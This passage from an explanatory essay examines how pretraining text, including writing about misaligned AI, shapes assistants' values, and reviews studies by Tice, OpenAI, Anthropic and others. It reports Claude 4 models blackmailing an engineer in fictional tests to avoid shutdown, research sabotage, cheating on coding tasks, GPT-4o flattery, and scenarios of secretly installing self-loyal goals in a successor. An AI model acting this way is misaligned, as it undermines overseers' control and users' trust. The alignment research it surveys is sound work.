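Later text can also leak into the corpus, which would make a historical model more modern than it should be. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. An early version of the 1913 model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because a library had catalogued a long-running journal of the US House of Representatives under its first year, 1789. Such leaks seem to be uncommon. In Luo and colleagues' test, talkie's chat version showed real knowledge of 53.3% of historical events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. They note that leaked social values are harder to detect than leaked facts, because someone has to think of the right question and then judge the answer.

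Post-training also brings in modern influence. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to converse using examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in lists after this process, like a modern chatbot. The judge rated how well talkie followed instructions, not its morals, but the process may have changed some of the content of its answers as well as their form. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting their model's training answers to words from a historical source passage and common words such as "the".

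Talkie's chat version kept most of the base model's preference for old prose. In the test by Underwood and colleagues, it favoured the authentic passage 23.8% of the time, compared with 24.9% for the base model. It is not known whether its moral verdicts changed as little. Yakura and colleagues describe their historical model as instruction-tuned in one place and not instruction-tuned in another, so it is unclear how much Claude influenced their results.

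### How large could a corpus effect be?

Choosing contested questions and comparing talkie with a commercial assistant probably exaggerated the difference, while leaked text and a modern judge probably reduced it. No one can express the effect in percentage points. Still, the result makes it likely that replacing nearly all of a model's training text can reverse its usual judgment on questions where social attitudes have changed, such as whether a wife should work. Neither scanning errors nor a lack of ability would readily explain a consistent, reasoned objection to interracial marriage.

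Differences between companies should be far smaller, because their models have a common source. Levine and colleagues observe that modern models are all closely related, having learned from the web either directly or through text written by other models. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a base model expresses an opinion about as often as its corpus does, and that two corpora are identical except for a share d of their text. Then

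difference between the models = d × (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of the unshared text on the subject that express the opinion. Let 90% of modern writers on the subject approve of married women working, and 20% of writers before 1931 (both figures are invented). Two models with nothing in common would differ by 70 percentage points. If two companies shared 95% of their text, and the rest differed as sharply as 1930 does from today, their models would differ by 3.5 points. In practice, two modern archives would rarely disagree that much.

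The relevant share, d, is the share of text about the subject in question, not of the whole corpus. Tice and colleagues produced a 25-point effect by adding about 1% to a model's pretraining data, which would be impossible if d were 0.01, but the added documents made up a much larger part of what the model learned about AI systems under pressure. Historical text therefore gives a reasonable upper limit for subjects that people have written about at length in every period, such as marriage, punishment and work, but not for subjects that hardly anyone wrote about before 1931, including how an AI system should behave.

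## Does writing about AI change how an AI assistant behaves?

Modern corpora contain a lot of writing about AI systems behaving badly, including films and novels about machines that turn on their makers and safety researchers' detailed accounts of how an AI system might deceive its developers or resist a shutdown. If the persona selection model is right and the assistant is a character drawn from the corpus, warnings about misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) could help produce it. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

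Tice and colleagues tested this idea by pretraining matched models from scratch, in the experiment cited earlier as an example of a corpus effect. Few other studies have varied the pretraining text while controlling so well for other differences.

### Four models

Each of the four models has 6.9 billion parameters. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining used another 50 billion tokens, which included longer documents, higher-quality text and about a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions meant to familiarise the models with the test's format.

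The baseline model trained on ordinary text. For the filtered model, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove writing about AI. They excluded any document that mentioned Skynet, HAL 9000, OpenAI or "large language models", but excluded a document that mentioned a robot only if it also contained a word such as "kills", "deceives" or "dangerous". The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating some of the remaining text. They preferred removing too much to removing too little, so the filter also caught harmless pages, such as a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI.

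The other two models trained on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries. The AI systems in one model's documents chose harmful or deceptive actions, while those in the other's chose the aligned action, often after considering the alternative and explaining why they rejected it.

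The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote based on texts about AI safety. In one, an AI system designing its successor can either give it the goals in the official specification or secretly make it loyal to the system's own values. The machine-written documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. None covered the other 1,503, which were based on a textbook. The researchers asked every question in eight ways, half of them with the two options in reverse order.

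### What the models chose

The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained models also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model, matching documents | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, matching documents | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
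| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Before post-training, the documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to the held-out questions. Those questions were new to the models but described the same dangers as the documents, such as deception and the pursuit of power. Removing text about AI also helped. The documents about misaligned AI had only the small, local effect described earlier.

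All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. This narrowed the gap between the baseline and the aligned-text model from 36 points to 25. The aligned-text model did not improve, and its rate was 13% without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned users who ask for dangerous or toxic material and contained little about AI systems that seek power. In terms of the earlier toy model, post-training supplied weak evidence about this part of the assistant's character, so the pretraining text continued to influence it.

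Adding documents about aligned AI to the training data modestly lowered the models' test performance. Across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities, they scored 2 to 4 percentage points below the baseline on average.

### Bad examples, better behaviour

The strangest result in the table is the 21% for the model trained on text about misaligned AI. It was the worst of the four models before post-training but clearly better than the baseline afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on text about bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They cite a study by Kenneth Li and others in which toxic text in pretraining led to a model that was easier to make polite.

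Two further models count against this explanation. The researchers trained one on the misaligned documents only during midtraining, and the other only in a short final stage after it. Both were also trained on thousands of examples of bad behaviour, but they chose the misaligned action 67% and 74% of the time before post-training, and 42% and 43% afterwards, well above the baseline's 34%. Perhaps only long exposure helps. But the model trained on such documents throughout had already begun to improve at the start of midtraining, when the proportion of misaligned text had not changed, and Tice and colleagues have no explanation for that. They could train each model only once, so chance may explain part of the results.

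The documents about aligned AI worked well even when added late. A model that saw them only in the final stage chose the misaligned action 1% of the time before post-training and 9% afterwards. It matched the model that saw them throughout, with less than a tenth as many added tokens. The model that saw them only in midtraining chose the misaligned action 14% of the time after post-training. A developer could therefore get most of the effect without restarting pretraining, and generating a billion tokens of these documents costs only about $500.

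### Character beyond the scenarios

Tice and colleagues tested whether the documents had made the model better behaved in general or only in the kind of dilemma they described. They gave the models a personality test of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions. In one, a user asks whether it is acceptable to destroy a rival's business as revenge. Before post-training, the aligned-text model scored lower than the baseline on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but the models hardly differed on the five broad personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness. Post-training then removed most of the differences. The documents therefore had a large effect in stories about AI systems under pressure and a small one almost everywhere else.

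The researchers rewrote public-domain fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the characters a cheerful and loyal AI companion, and used these stories in midtraining. Documents modelled on the test scenarios reduced misaligned choices far more than the stories did. Most of a novel's text is plot and scenery, and a story set on a Mississippi raft has little in common with the test scenarios.

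The aligned text did not protect against emergent misalignment either. All four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Training the post-trained models instead on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions generally left their misalignment rates unchanged.

### What a two-option test can hide

A model that guesses, or always picks the first option, will choose the misaligned action half the time. The baseline's 45% and the misaligned-text model's 51% are both close to that. Suppose that a model guesses on a share g of the questions and chooses the misaligned action at a rate m on the rest:

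observed rate = g × 0.5 + (1 − g) × m

With g at 0.8 and m at 0.25, the observed rate is 45%. If the model learned to follow the questions better and g fell to 0.1, the rate would drop to about 28% with no change in the model's disposition. Training on thousands of documents about the situations in the test might well help a model follow the questions. The baseline model's answers also depended more on the order of the options than any other model's did.

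Guessing can't fully explain the results, because the late documents about misaligned AI raised the rate to 74%. Documents with the same subjects but opposite endings moved the rate in opposite directions, so the models had learned something about how AI systems behave. The formula is mainly a reason to doubt the size of the improvement from 45% to 9%.

The improvement also looks less remarkable next to the results of other open models. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, which were not trained on the added documents, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time when given the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. These models differ from the baseline in many ways, including much longer pretraining, but they show that a model of this size can reach a low rate by other means and that the baseline was easy to beat. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action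 less than 1% of the time, so the test is too easy to separate the leading commercial models.

Answering a multiple-choice question is also different from taking an action. The models were too small for long tasks with tools, where an AI system would have to notice an opportunity to misbehave without being given a list of choices.

### Replication on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a replication that includes such tasks. OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini after ordinary pretraining and made three versions, training one on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

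On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three versions did much better. The pattern did not hold in more realistic tests. On five of seven chat tests, the aligned and misaligned documents produced similar scores. The aligned documents helped in a scenario that gives the model a reason to blackmail someone, while the misaligned documents helped on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the model acted as an agent and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

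On every chat test, the model trained with either set of documents behaved at least as well as the version trained without them. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment makes the subject more prominent to the model, whether the AI in the text behaves well or badly. This would also help explain why bad examples improved the smaller models' behaviour. These results fit poorly with a simple version of the persona account, in which stories about deceptive machines should make a deceptive assistant more likely. The two may be compatible, because such stories usually make clear that the machine is misbehaving. A model could learn from them what counts as misconduct as well as how common it is, and post-training could then use that knowledge.

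The replication used one set of documents, about 340 million tokens, and added them late in training, so other text, or text added earlier, might have a larger effect. Still, it is the closest available test of the original documents in a model similar to a commercial one, and their effect weakened as the test scenarios became less like those in the documents.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied why such effects might be fragile, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign voyages to trading crews, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies gave the same answer. When the policies later conflicted, the model followed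 the charter 90% of the time.

Description alone had a strong effect, but a small share of contrary examples undid it. When 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation, so asking about its values would not have predicted its choices.

Baines and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules. The documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone apply them. Text about good conduct seems to have the most influence when post-training doesn't cover that conduct and when the text shows it in detail.

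### Moral reflections in the corpus

All of these documents describe AI systems from the outside. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026) instead has the future assistant comment on ordinary web pages as it "reads" them. The researchers gave a Qwen model a constitution, a set of principles for the assistant, and had it write short first-person reflections that averaged 53 tokens and cited the relevant articles of the constitution. They inserted one into each of 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus. Half of this text was harmful and half was harmless, so that the assistant's voice would not appear only beside harmful text. A special marker preceded each reflection and later introduced the assistant's replies in post-training.

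The researchers trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens: one with no reflections, one with the harmful documents filtered out, one with reflections throughout, one with reflections only in the last stage, and one with both. The reflections made up about 0.55% of the training tokens. The early and late versions were trained on the same reflections, so the experiment tests timing more cleanly than the one by Tice and colleagues, whose late models were trained on far fewer of the added documents.

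The timing of the reflections mattered a good deal. One test offered four answers to each question, only one of which complied with the constitution. Including reflections throughout pretraining clearly improved the score, while including them only in the last stage had little effect. On the harder questions, the model that saw reflections throughout scored 14 percentage points higher than the one that saw them only in the last stage.

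The researchers also tested the models on moral dilemmas that the reflections had not targeted. In one, an AI system discovers faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. Across dilemmas of this kind, the early version chose the risky option 19 points less often than the late version and 18 points less often than the model with no reflections. It also gave the highest priority to truthfulness and justice, rather than to learning and creativity as the versions without early reflections did.

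Late reflections made the model at least as resistant as early ones did to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. This may partly reconcile the two studies. Text added near the end of training seems good at changing specific responses, such as refusing a dangerous request or choosing the safe option in a familiar scenario, while broader priorities may need longer exposure. The evidence that broader priorities need longer exposure is thin, however. In a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model, the early version's advantage over the late one on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. The advantage may grow with scale, as the researchers believe, or the larger models may differ partly by chance.

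The early version's special advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. The researchers had rewritten the replies in the post-training data to express the same persona as the reflections, and the advantage disappeared when they used the original replies. But the pretraining text had some effect of its own. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the early version still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate, while the model with no reflections never cited it.

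The effect also depends on who is speaking in the text. In the smaller model, third-person reflections or simple summaries of the documents left scores on the constitution test close to those of the model with no reflections. Nearly everything people publish about AI is in the third person, so ordinary commentary on what AI systems should do may influence an assistant's values much less than the same number of words in the assistant's own voice.

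These results come from small models that never went through reinforcement learning. For the constitution and dilemma tests, the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the options, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

### What developers do with such text

Anthropic already uses this kind of text to train its commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes training on machine-written documents about Claude's constitution (the company's model specification) and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

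Kutasov and colleagues began their work after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to prevent their own shutdown. They concluded that the safety training had mostly covered ordinary conversation rather than situations where the model acts as an agent with tools. They think that in those situations the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research in a test scenario much more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

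Training an experimental model on positive stories and documents about the constitution reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail. Some showed characters with what the researchers call good "mental health", who set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of these stories reduced misbehaviour in the tests by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

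Training on fiction worked at Anthropic, although it had failed in the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The Claude models are far more capable, which may help them apply the lesson of a quiet story to a dangerous situation. Anthropic's stories also explain the character's reasons and follow the same constitution as the rest of the training.

Anthropic and OpenAI also reached different conclusions about whether the documents' benefit lasts through reinforcement learning. It lasted in Anthropic's experiment, which used tasks that reward harmless behaviour. OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. The benefit of documents about good conduct may last only if later training rewards the same conduct, though the two companies also used different documents, models and tests.

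The improvement in the released Claude models can't all be credited to the documents, because Anthropic changed its post-training at the same time. Some of those changes were very effective by themselves. For example, training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas brought misbehaviour in similar tests close to zero. OpenAI presents its own work with such documents as an early experiment and does not say whether its released models are trained on them.

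A related method shows how text of this kind could make assistants diverge. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026) describes training a model on documents that discuss its specification and the reasons behind it, before any fine-tuning for good behaviour. Training two models on different accounts of their intended character can make them generalise differently from identical fine-tuning. In tests of AI agents, Anthropic found that training on 41 million tokens of such documents before fine-tuning reduced misconduct more than fine-tuning alone, whether the fine-tuning used 1,250 examples or 80,000.

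Because this training happens before post-training, the documents count as part of the corpus. They are a tiny part of it, but each company can write them around its own specification, and its rivals can't buy them from a publisher the way any company can buy science fiction about murderous computers.

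## Does later training erase what the corpus taught?

After a model learns from its corpus, it goes through post-training before people use it. Post-training could erase the corpus's effects on the model. It could also leave them intact, at least on subjects that the post-training examples don't cover, or strengthen them, so that a slight leaning in the base model becomes a firm habit.

Suppose two companies pretrain models on different corpora and then post-train them in much the same way. If post-training overwrites the effects of the corpus, the two assistants will end up alike. If it overwrites them only on subjects that both companies train heavily, such as refusing to help with weapons, the assistants will agree on those subjects and differ on the rest. If it amplifies them, the assistants may differ more than the base models did, and comparing the base models would understate the difference.

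The same process can produce all of these outcomes. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for an ideal form of reinforcement learning that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point:

P(answer after) = P(answer before) × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by a factor that depends only on β and the two answers' rewards. As in the earlier toy model, this factor is the same for two models trained with the same β and rewards.

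Suppose that, because of their corpora, model A gives a certain answer 2% of the time and model B gives it 0.5% of the time (the numbers are invented). If later training multiplies the odds of that answer by 50 in both models, the rates rise to 50% and 20%, and the gap grows from 1.5 percentage points to 30. Multiplying the odds by 5,000 instead gives 99% and 96%, a gap of only 3 points. If all answers earn the same reward, the rates don't change. Real training rarely matches this idealized calculation, and rewarding one kind of answer can affect others.

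### What each stage changes

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) traces the values of one 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant through its training. The researchers tested the base model and the model after each of four later stages: fine-tuning on reasoning, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, preference training and reinforcement learning. Their test has 43,960 user requests, each involving a choice between two of 265 values. For each request, Claude Opus 4 wrote 14 sample replies, ranging from strongly against each value to strongly for it. A language model used these samples as a scale to score how far Olmo's reply favoured each value, and the value with the higher score won the pairing.

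A Bradley-Terry model turns these wins into scores, much as chess ratings turn games into a ranking. It assumes that

P(value i beats value j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

and finds the scores s that best fit all the results. Two values with equal scores would each win half their pairings, and a value with a lead of one point would win 73% of them. Beating a value that usually wins raises a score more than beating one that usually loses. The scores are relative, so they can't show a model expressing all its values more strongly.

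Olmo's values shifted most during instruction fine-tuning and preference training, less during reasoning fine-tuning, and least during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning, which included examples of safe behaviour, raised protective values such as "trauma responsiveness". Preference training then lowered these values and raised less cautious ones, such as "luxury" and "goal orientation". The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning changed little because it rewarded only checkable answers. That may be part of the reason, but the Olmo developers also report using a model to judge open-ended conversation at this stage.

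Some of these shifts may reflect a single change in how often the model refuses requests. For certain values, such as intellectual property rights, the sample replies that most favour the value are often refusals, so a model that refuses more often will seem to favour those values more strongly. The researchers wrote a second version of the test without refusals, which weakened the link between refusals and these values but did not remove it.

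The researchers also tried to predict the shifts from the training data alone. In one method, they represented each preference pair by the difference between the model's activations for the preferred and rejected replies. They represented each value in a similar way and predicted that the values whose representations were closest to the average training example would rise most. The predictions were generally better than chance, even with 1% of the data, but the researchers call the results somewhat inconclusive. Many values rise and fall together with refusals, so a method that detected only a change in refusals would often seem to predict changes in values. The method also ranks the changes without estimating their size.

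Training on one set of preference pairs about harmlessness made Olmo less safe, contrary to what the pairs suggested. The preferred replies were safer than the rejected ones, but they were still less safe than the replies Olmo would have given on its own. The effect of a training example therefore depends on what the model already does, which would also make the effect of a new corpus hard to predict from its contents.

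Olmo had only one pretraining corpus, so it can't show whether differences between corpora survive later training. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from the Qwen3 family. In both families, as described earlier, WildChat made answers on immigration more neutral and Alpaca made them more supportive. These shifts match the fine-tuning data, in which 72.3% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples took a supportive stance. The smaller Llama model came close to its peak neutrality after only 9% of its training on WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues don't report how large a gap between the families remained, but fine-tuning strongly influenced both.

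Preference training on two popular datasets then had less effect, mostly changing the probability of a stance by 0.2 or less. The largest change Bhatia and colleagues list is a rise of 0.27 in support on climate change. They found that the preferred and rejected replies in these datasets usually differed in style rather than position, so they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one reply supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supporting replies as preferred, a common method called direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. Another method, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, had no effect.

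Preference training can therefore change a model's values considerably if the paired replies express different values. In Olmo's preference data they probably did, at least in how readily they complied with harmful requests.

### One recipe, several base models

A more direct test gives the same post-training to models with different pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two open models, an early Olmo and Google's T5, and fine-tuned each base model three times on its own instruction data and three times on the other's. They tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which a model suggests a higher figure after a question that mentions 74%.

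The resulting models resembled others with the same base model more than others with the same instruction data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014, so even the best grouping was loose. The researchers had used a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model, which might have exaggerated the base model's influence, but they found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

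Christian and colleagues looked for differences closer to values in reward models, which score an assistant's replies during reinforcement learning and are usually built from an existing language model. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built from Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest. Across ten reward models, those built from Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those built from Gemma ranked words about relationships higher.

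The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even then a similar gap between Qwen and the other two families remained. One-word answers are a limited measure of values, but a reward model's preferences can influence any assistant trained with it. Pretraining data could therefore affect an assistant twice, through its own pretraining and through the reward model that scores its answers.

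In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied politeness by asking models what someone would say about, for instance, a friend's cake that deserved one star. From choices such as "not amazing", they estimated how much weight a model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model with every combination of two feedback datasets and two training methods. The largest shifts in these priorities came in the first quarter of this training. In every combination, Qwen still gave more weight to being informative than Llama did.

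With one of the two methods, all four models did converge on a similar balance between appearing informative and appearing kind. Each model also went through the feedback data only once, so longer training might have closed more of the gaps.

These experiments show that differences between model families often survive identical post-training. They don't show that pretraining text caused those differences, because Llama, Gemma and Qwen also differ in size and design. The studies by Christian and colleagues and by Murthy and colleagues also both started from assistants that the companies had already post-trained. But Christian and colleagues found the freedom-and-love pattern in the pretrained models too, so the companies' post-training can't be its only source.

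### Differences that appear late

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied only the training text. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model that had already trained on 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% as many, from a single source: web pages, more strictly filtered web pages, writing about values and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics or machine-written educational text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those replies. All six copies then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training.

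After fine-tuning, the copies scored within about one point of one another on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. A developer would have considered them interchangeable. The researchers then measured how much refusal each copy lost during preference training:

erosion = refusal rate before − refusal rate after

The web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0. On one set of unsafe prompts, the rates fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points, respectively. Reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers produced the same pattern. Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the safety-text copy's refusal rate fell far less.

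The formula for ideal training can't explain this result if the copies really did answer alike before preference training, because it predicts they would stay alike. But the scores were only averages, so the copies may have answered individual prompts differently. They may also have differed in ways that affected how they learned but not yet how they answered. Testing models after one stage of post-training is therefore not enough to show that a corpus effect has disappeared.

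The protection appeared only if the safety text came last, and the writing about values gave little or none. The protection nearly disappeared when the final text amounted to a few hundredths of a percent of earlier training. Lu and colleagues also found the effect in a second small model, Pythia, but it concerns refusing harmful requests, which is narrower than political or moral judgement.

Other studies give more direct evidence of amplification. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and assistant versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Post-training had strengthened an existing tendency to agree with the user. Parts of the base model already carried a user's stated opinion towards the answer, and the ten strongest of these parts had more than twice as much effect in the assistant. The parts that retrieve answers had hardly changed.

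In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, most of the gap between models trained with and without moral reflections appeared only after post-training. At the end of pretraining, a model with reflections throughout scored 52.1% on the constitution test and one without them 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rewritten post-training replies described earlier made the gap more likely to grow. A company that writes its midtraining documents and post-training examples around one specification would create similar conditions.

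### Do models return to their earlier behaviour?

Even if post-training hides a corpus effect, further training might bring it back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when someone fine-tunes them again. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data, and predicts how much a small new dataset will worsen its fit to the older ones:

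size of old dataset × loss of fit ≈ constant

If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as post-training, training the model further on a new dataset would damage its fit to the post-training data roughly 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further.

Researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 and a Gemma model on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on the most examples in the first round began the second with the best scores, but their scores fell fastest and ended up below the others'. The initial drop was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in snapshots of a small model taken after it had been pretrained on more text.

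A second test trained a model towards either an earlier or a later stage of its own fine-tuning. Training towards the earlier stage gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although in one the errors were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). Training error also depends on how predictable the target text is, so it doesn't measure only the model's resistance to change.

The main difficulty is that the second round of fine-tuning taught the opposite behaviour directly. A model that learns to write hostile reviews from hostile reviews isn't necessarily returning to its pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated material would be a better test. Tice and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier, and their models' behaviour generally stayed the same. Elasticity may explain why a small amount of harmful training can undo safety training, but it is weak evidence that the values of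 a corpus return by themselves.

### Installing a character

The best evidence that later training overwrites what the corpus taught comes from character training, post-training designed to give an assistant chosen traits. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training*, and used it to make the Llama personalities that all declined to help someone buy steroids. They began with about ten first-person statements describing a character. Another model wrote replies in that character, and preference training taught the original model to favour these over its own. The resulting model then wrote 12,000 descriptions of itself and conversations with itself, and was trained on those too.

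They applied the recipe to Llama, Qwen and Gemma assistants. To measure character, they told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which, and had a judge decide which it had chosen. Before this training, Qwen tended to be methodical, Llama colloquial and Gemma excitable, and the average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits was 0.44. After all three were trained to be "loving", the correlation was 0.87.

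The new character also persisted when users told the models to stop any role-play. But the traits mostly concern manner, and the model that served as judge had also written the preferred replies used in training. The correlation was 0.87 rather than 1, which may reflect some remaining differences or noise in the test.

Companies have used similar methods on released models. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes how Anthropic first used character training in 2024, on Claude 3, to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The model wrote questions relevant to a trait, answered them and ranked its answers by how well they showed that trait. In April 2025, an OpenAI update based on users' thumbs-up ratings made GPT-4o flatter people and encourage their bad ideas. OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem before release, and the company withdrew the update within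 days. Neither the change nor its reversal required new pretraining.

Character training brought the three model families together because Maiya and colleagues trained on the kind of trait they measured, and their preferred and rejected replies differed sharply in it. The ordinary preference data used by Christian and colleagues and by Murthy and colleagues left gaps between the families because it was meant to make replies better in general. This explanation fits the results of Bhatia and colleagues, whose preference training had a large effect only when the preferred and rejected replies took opposite sides. A company can probably overwrite a corpus effect that it knows about and is willing to train against, but it is less likely to remove one that it hasn't looked for.

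Even if later training erased what the corpus taught, rival assistants would not necessarily become alike, because companies post-train with different goals. *Whose Norms?* reports that post-training made Llama more willing to put personal preferences ahead of cultural norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral less willing. Lambert says that companies with similar goals can also get very different results if one works harder than the other to make its model follow its specification.

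### Very long reinforcement learning

The leading companies now use far more reinforcement learning than most of these experiments did. In the formula for ideal training, weakening the penalty for changing the model increases β. As β grows, two models converge on questions where one answer earns more reward than the others, but keep their differences where all answers earn the same reward. So even long training on mathematics should preserve a corpus's effect on a model's views about what grown children owe their parents. Olmo's values changed only slightly during reinforcement learning, which is consistent with this.

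But the greatest-common-divisor experiment shows that a reward can change behaviour it doesn't target. Training on arithmetic made both models refuse fewer harmful requests, and the size of the drop depended partly on the text each model had trained on last. A longer run could change many unrewarded tendencies in this way, and it might widen a gap between two models as easily as close it.

A long training run can also make a model's behavior depend more on what a grader seems likely to reward, as the snapshots of OpenAI's o3 showed. Two companies' models could therefore behave alike on graded tasks, even if their corpora differed, and still give different advice in conversation. Testing this would require giving two models pretrained on different corpora the same long training run and measuring their values along the way, on graded tasks and in ordinary conversation.

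## How much do the labs' corpora differ?

Researchers can make two corpora as different as they like, but the companies behind the leading models mostly start from the same web. Most of these companies no longer publish the details of their corpora, so it is hard to tell how much they differ beyond that.

In 2020, OpenAI published the breakdown of GPT-3's training data. The mix was 60% filtered Common Crawl pages, 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% books from two collections and 3% Wikipedia. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no breakdown, citing competition and safety. Meta disclosed in 2024 that Llama 3 had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly half of them general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. These categories don't show which websites or books Meta used. Anthropic's documents on new Claude models name only broad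 kinds of data, such as public web pages, private data from third parties and text written by its own models.

The training data for GPT-3 and Olmo 3 both combined web crawls with Wikipedia and with books or academic papers. The newer corpora, used for Llama 3 and Olmo 3, also include code. The corpora that labs keep secret almost certainly draw on the same kinds of source. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could complete the Chinese propaganda phrases, which is a small piece of evidence that their corpora share sources.

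### One crawl, different mixes

Companies that use exactly the same sources can still end up with different corpora, because each decides which pages to discard and which to repeat. Let aᵢ be the share of one company's training text that comes from source i, and bᵢ the share for another company. If both use the same documents within each source, then

overlap = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ)

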